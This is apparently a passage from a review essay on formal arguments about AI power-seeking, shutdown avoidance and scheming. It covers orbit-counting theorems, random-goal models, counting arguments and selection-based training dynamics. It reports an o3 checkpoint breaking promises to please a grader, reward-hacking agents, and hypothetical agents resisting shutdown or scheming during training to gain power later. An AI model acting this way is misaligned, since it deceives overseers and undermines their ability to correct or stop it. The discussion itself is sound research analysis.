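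The full orbit of this agent's values has 1,680 members. If the agent maximizes its average reward, 1,210 members favor continuing to run, 321 favor shutdown and 149 are ties, so those favoring continuing outnumber those favoring shutdown by about 3.8 to one. A preference for shutdown is still more likely if design and training make the average shutdown-favoring member more than about 3.8 times as likely as the average member that favors continuing.

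Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make the count relevant is to say that the agent is lucky. A slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it a permuted version of its values, and most of those versions would lead it to resist shutdown. He doubts this is true of intelligent agents that can learn values and are trained in reasonably well-chosen environments. His analogy is a man who meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't plausible that he could easily have had these values the other way around. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 means that helping comes out best in only six of the 24 permutations, but it doesn't make the man more likely to commit a crime.

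The analogy shows that extra bad options don't by themselves make a bad choice more probable. It doesn't show whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shaped the man's. Thorstad offers some evidence that it might. He told GPT-4o that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give tumors to every living human to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. The late o3 checkpoint in Højmark and colleagues' experiment usually broke its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks.

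Turner and colleagues had already answered part of the objection in 2021 by noting that good reward functions may be hard to specify. That is true, so we can't assume that k is large. But it doesn't mean that k is 1, because designers' mistakes aren't random permutations. Thorstad describes an agent that put a bucket over its head because its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end. Each reward function was close to what the designers wanted and went wrong in a way we can explain.

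Mistakes like these can still give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. The brick-stacking system can't collect its reward for the brick's height after someone turns it off, and neither could a system with the correct reward. The difficulty of specifying rewards may therefore support Turner and colleagues' worry, but that support depends on what the likely goals have in common, not on permutations.

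Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would take over. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The theorems still hold, since the reward function is supposed to include everything the agent values, but his point limits what we can infer from them. An agent could prefer to keep running and still be unwilling to permanently disempower humanity to do so, and Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about harm to others.

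### What random goals would imply

Even if an agent's goals are random, it isn't obvious that the agent will seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines a rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. He finds that the agent tends to favor choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires, and choices that allow it more choices later.

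The first tendency follows from averaging. Suppose an agent can have outcome a, outcome b, or a coin toss between c and d, and that it values each outcome at an independent random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single number is, so the coin toss is the best of the three choices only 7/24 of the time (about 29 percent) rather than a third.

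Gallow doesn't find a comparable tendency toward the other aims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed as useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the tendencies he does find support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

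Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favorable conclusion. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of outcomes. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximizes expected utility. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, he assumes that permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability. He also assumes that no range of utilities is impossible and that the agent is almost never indifferent among all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are uniform or independent.

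Each plan gives the agent a lottery, a probability for every outcome. Tarsney treats one position as more powerful than another if it makes a larger set of lotteries available, and he proves results for four meanings of "larger":

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | is more likely to choose it |
| every lottery the other offers, with room to shift each one slightly in any direction | is almost certain to choose it |
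| a relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | is at least as likely to choose it |
| a relabeled copy, with the same room around it | is more likely to choose it |

The third row is closest to the theorems about permuted rewards, and Tarsney shows why it guarantees no more than a tie. If the agent goes up, it gets outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The second is an extra option, but it only shifts more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. The agent therefore goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

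Survival fits the first row if we idealize a little. A destroyed agent has a single lottery left, and a surviving agent could get the same one by doing nothing. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but points out that they have consequences for risk-taking. If a position is more powerful in the second row's sense, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small chance of disaster to reach it.

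The main limitation is that many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets each of the other nine with probability 1/9. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second position, which is worth 1/4 instead of 1/9. If we know nothing about which outcomes the agent likes, it could be either kind, so to predict its choice we also need to know whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose.

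Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better anywhere else. By continuity, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power than in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and trying to get it means giving up a lot.

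Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could have any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Rivalry arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or close to it. He proves what follows from symmetric weights, which leaves open whether any training process produces them.

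### Counting the ways to scheme

A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the argument that many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, since behaving well in training helps it pursue almost any long-term goal afterward, while far fewer goals are ones its designers intended. In his "hazy" version of the argument, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. He doesn't claim that every goal is equally likely. He estimated the probability of scheming under standard training methods at about 25 percent.

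Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a network has learned to label its training images correctly, and 20 new images each need one of two labels. There are 1,048,576 ways to label them, all consistent with the training data. Only 211 of these, about 0.02 percent, get at least 18 images right. If training were equally likely to produce any of these labelings, networks would almost never do well on new images, but they routinely do. Belrose and Pope concluded that scheming was very unlikely to arise spontaneously, with a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

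Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that they should have counted settings of the network's weights rather than functions, because training chooses weights and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. For comparison, if we generate a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 20-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a particular 30-bit one. Simple functions have a similar advantage in neural networks, which helps explain why networks generalize. Hubinger had argued in 2022 that simplicity could favor schemers too, because a simple long-term goal plus good reasoning is enough to produce good behavior in training, whereas the goal that designers intend may be complicated.

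Belrose and Pope's example rules out weighting functions equally, but it doesn't support their figure of 0.1 percent, because removing an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. Hubinger's correction replaces equal weights with weights that depend on simplicity, but nobody yet knows how many bits a schemer's goal takes up in a real network, so the corrected count has no agreed result. The example doesn't refute Carlsmith's hazy version, which never depended on equal weights, but without them there is no way to derive his 25 percent from it.

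### Weights from simplicity

Researchers have begun to study what training favors in place of equal weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) examines an agent that learns to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese lies in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere with equal probability in the rest. The agent first learns to move up and left with equal probability. In the second stage, it heads reliably for the top-left region and passes through the cheese if it can. In the third, it goes directly to the cheese. At each transition, its policy becomes more complex and its regret falls, meaning it misses less reward by acting imperfectly.

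The measure of complexity comes from singular learning theory, which studies how many settings of a network's weights do almost equally well. For an idealized Bayesian learner, the theory gives a kind of policy a total weight of roughly

e^(−m·L) · m^(−λ),

where m is the amount of experience, L is how far the policy falls short of the best one, and λ is its complexity. Compare a simple policy with L = 0.1 and λ = 5 to a perfect one with L = 0 and λ = 15. At m = 100, the simple policy has about 10¹⁵ times as much weight. At about m = 650 they are equal, and at m = 1,000 the perfect policy leads by a factor of more than 10¹³. Gradient-based training isn't exactly Bayesian, so these figures are only illustrative, but factors of this size would swamp a majority of 99 to one or a million to one.

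The agent in the second stage also shows which wrong goals to expect. It behaves as if its goal were to reach the top-left corner. Like the CoinRun agent's goal, this is a simple pattern that earned reward in much of the training, and it does not resemble a random shuffle of the cells' rewards.

### Weights from selection

Language models begin reinforcement learning with many habits that they learned earlier, so the process resembles selection in a population. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this comparison to predict how common a behavior will become. In the training method it studies, the model answers the same prompt several times, and an answer's advantage measures how much better it scores than the rest of the group. If a behavior occurs in a fraction π of the answers and its average advantage is Ā, each batch of training raises the behavior's weight, on a logarithmic scale,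 by

κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant for the whole training recipe. At the same advantage, a behavior that occurs in half of the answers therefore gains 50 times as fast as one that occurs in one percent of them. Prevalence before reinforcement learning already predicted behaviors relevant to alignment, but prevalence and advantage together predicted them more accurately. The researchers fitted the constant on a single run, and the equation then also predicted how far changes to the reward function would suppress misbehavior.

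This helps explain why the choice among training-compatible goals is hard to predict. If two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training, they earn the same reward, so direct selection favors neither. Their relative weights then depend on how common each was at the start and on what other traits come with it.

A trait can spread without earning reward if it tends to accompany something that does. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it mentions the grader in 60 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the incorrect ones. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50 to 75 percent and changes nothing else, mentions of the grader rise from 50 to 55 percent. The increase equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability, which biologists call the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*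 (2026) tests the equation on a small simulated policy. A trait that wasn't in the reward function became more common when it was positively correlated with the quality of the actions and less common when the correlation was negative, and the equation's predictions closely matched the observed curves. A trait that none of the available actions had could not change in frequency, whereas an orbit includes every permutation, even those that correspond to nothing the model does.

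Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, turns this approach into a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework divides the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures and gives each a numerical value. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. It is meant to help people identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait spread so they can try to change it. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

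*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which this happens. On each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward or relies on habits specific to that task. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more often the agent uses it. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it starts out more effective or if the agent gets better at it much faster. With many environments, what the agent learns in one can carry over to the others. If reasoning about reward is more effective on average and carries over at least as well as the specific habits do, adding environments helps it become dominant, and it can do so even if the agent is very unlikely to use it at first. In the simplest version, multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in that initial probability.

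The post warns that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task through specific habits doesn't help the agent do it by reasoning about reward. A commenter added that the equations ignore how hard each skill is to learn, and that reward-seeking might not be worth learning if it depends on the specific skills anyway. The same equations could describe power-seeking that earns reward in many training environments. Unlike an orbit majority, this reason for power-seeking to spread would depend on the tasks developers actually use, and they could test it by changing those tasks.

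The evidence from real training runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to make models more attentive to the grader because this strategy earns high reward under almost any reward function, and the later o3 checkpoints did side with the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One replication, done during a training course, can't establish why the two models differ. But if the result holds up, a strategy that earns high reward under almost any reward function can still fail to become more common in a particular training run.
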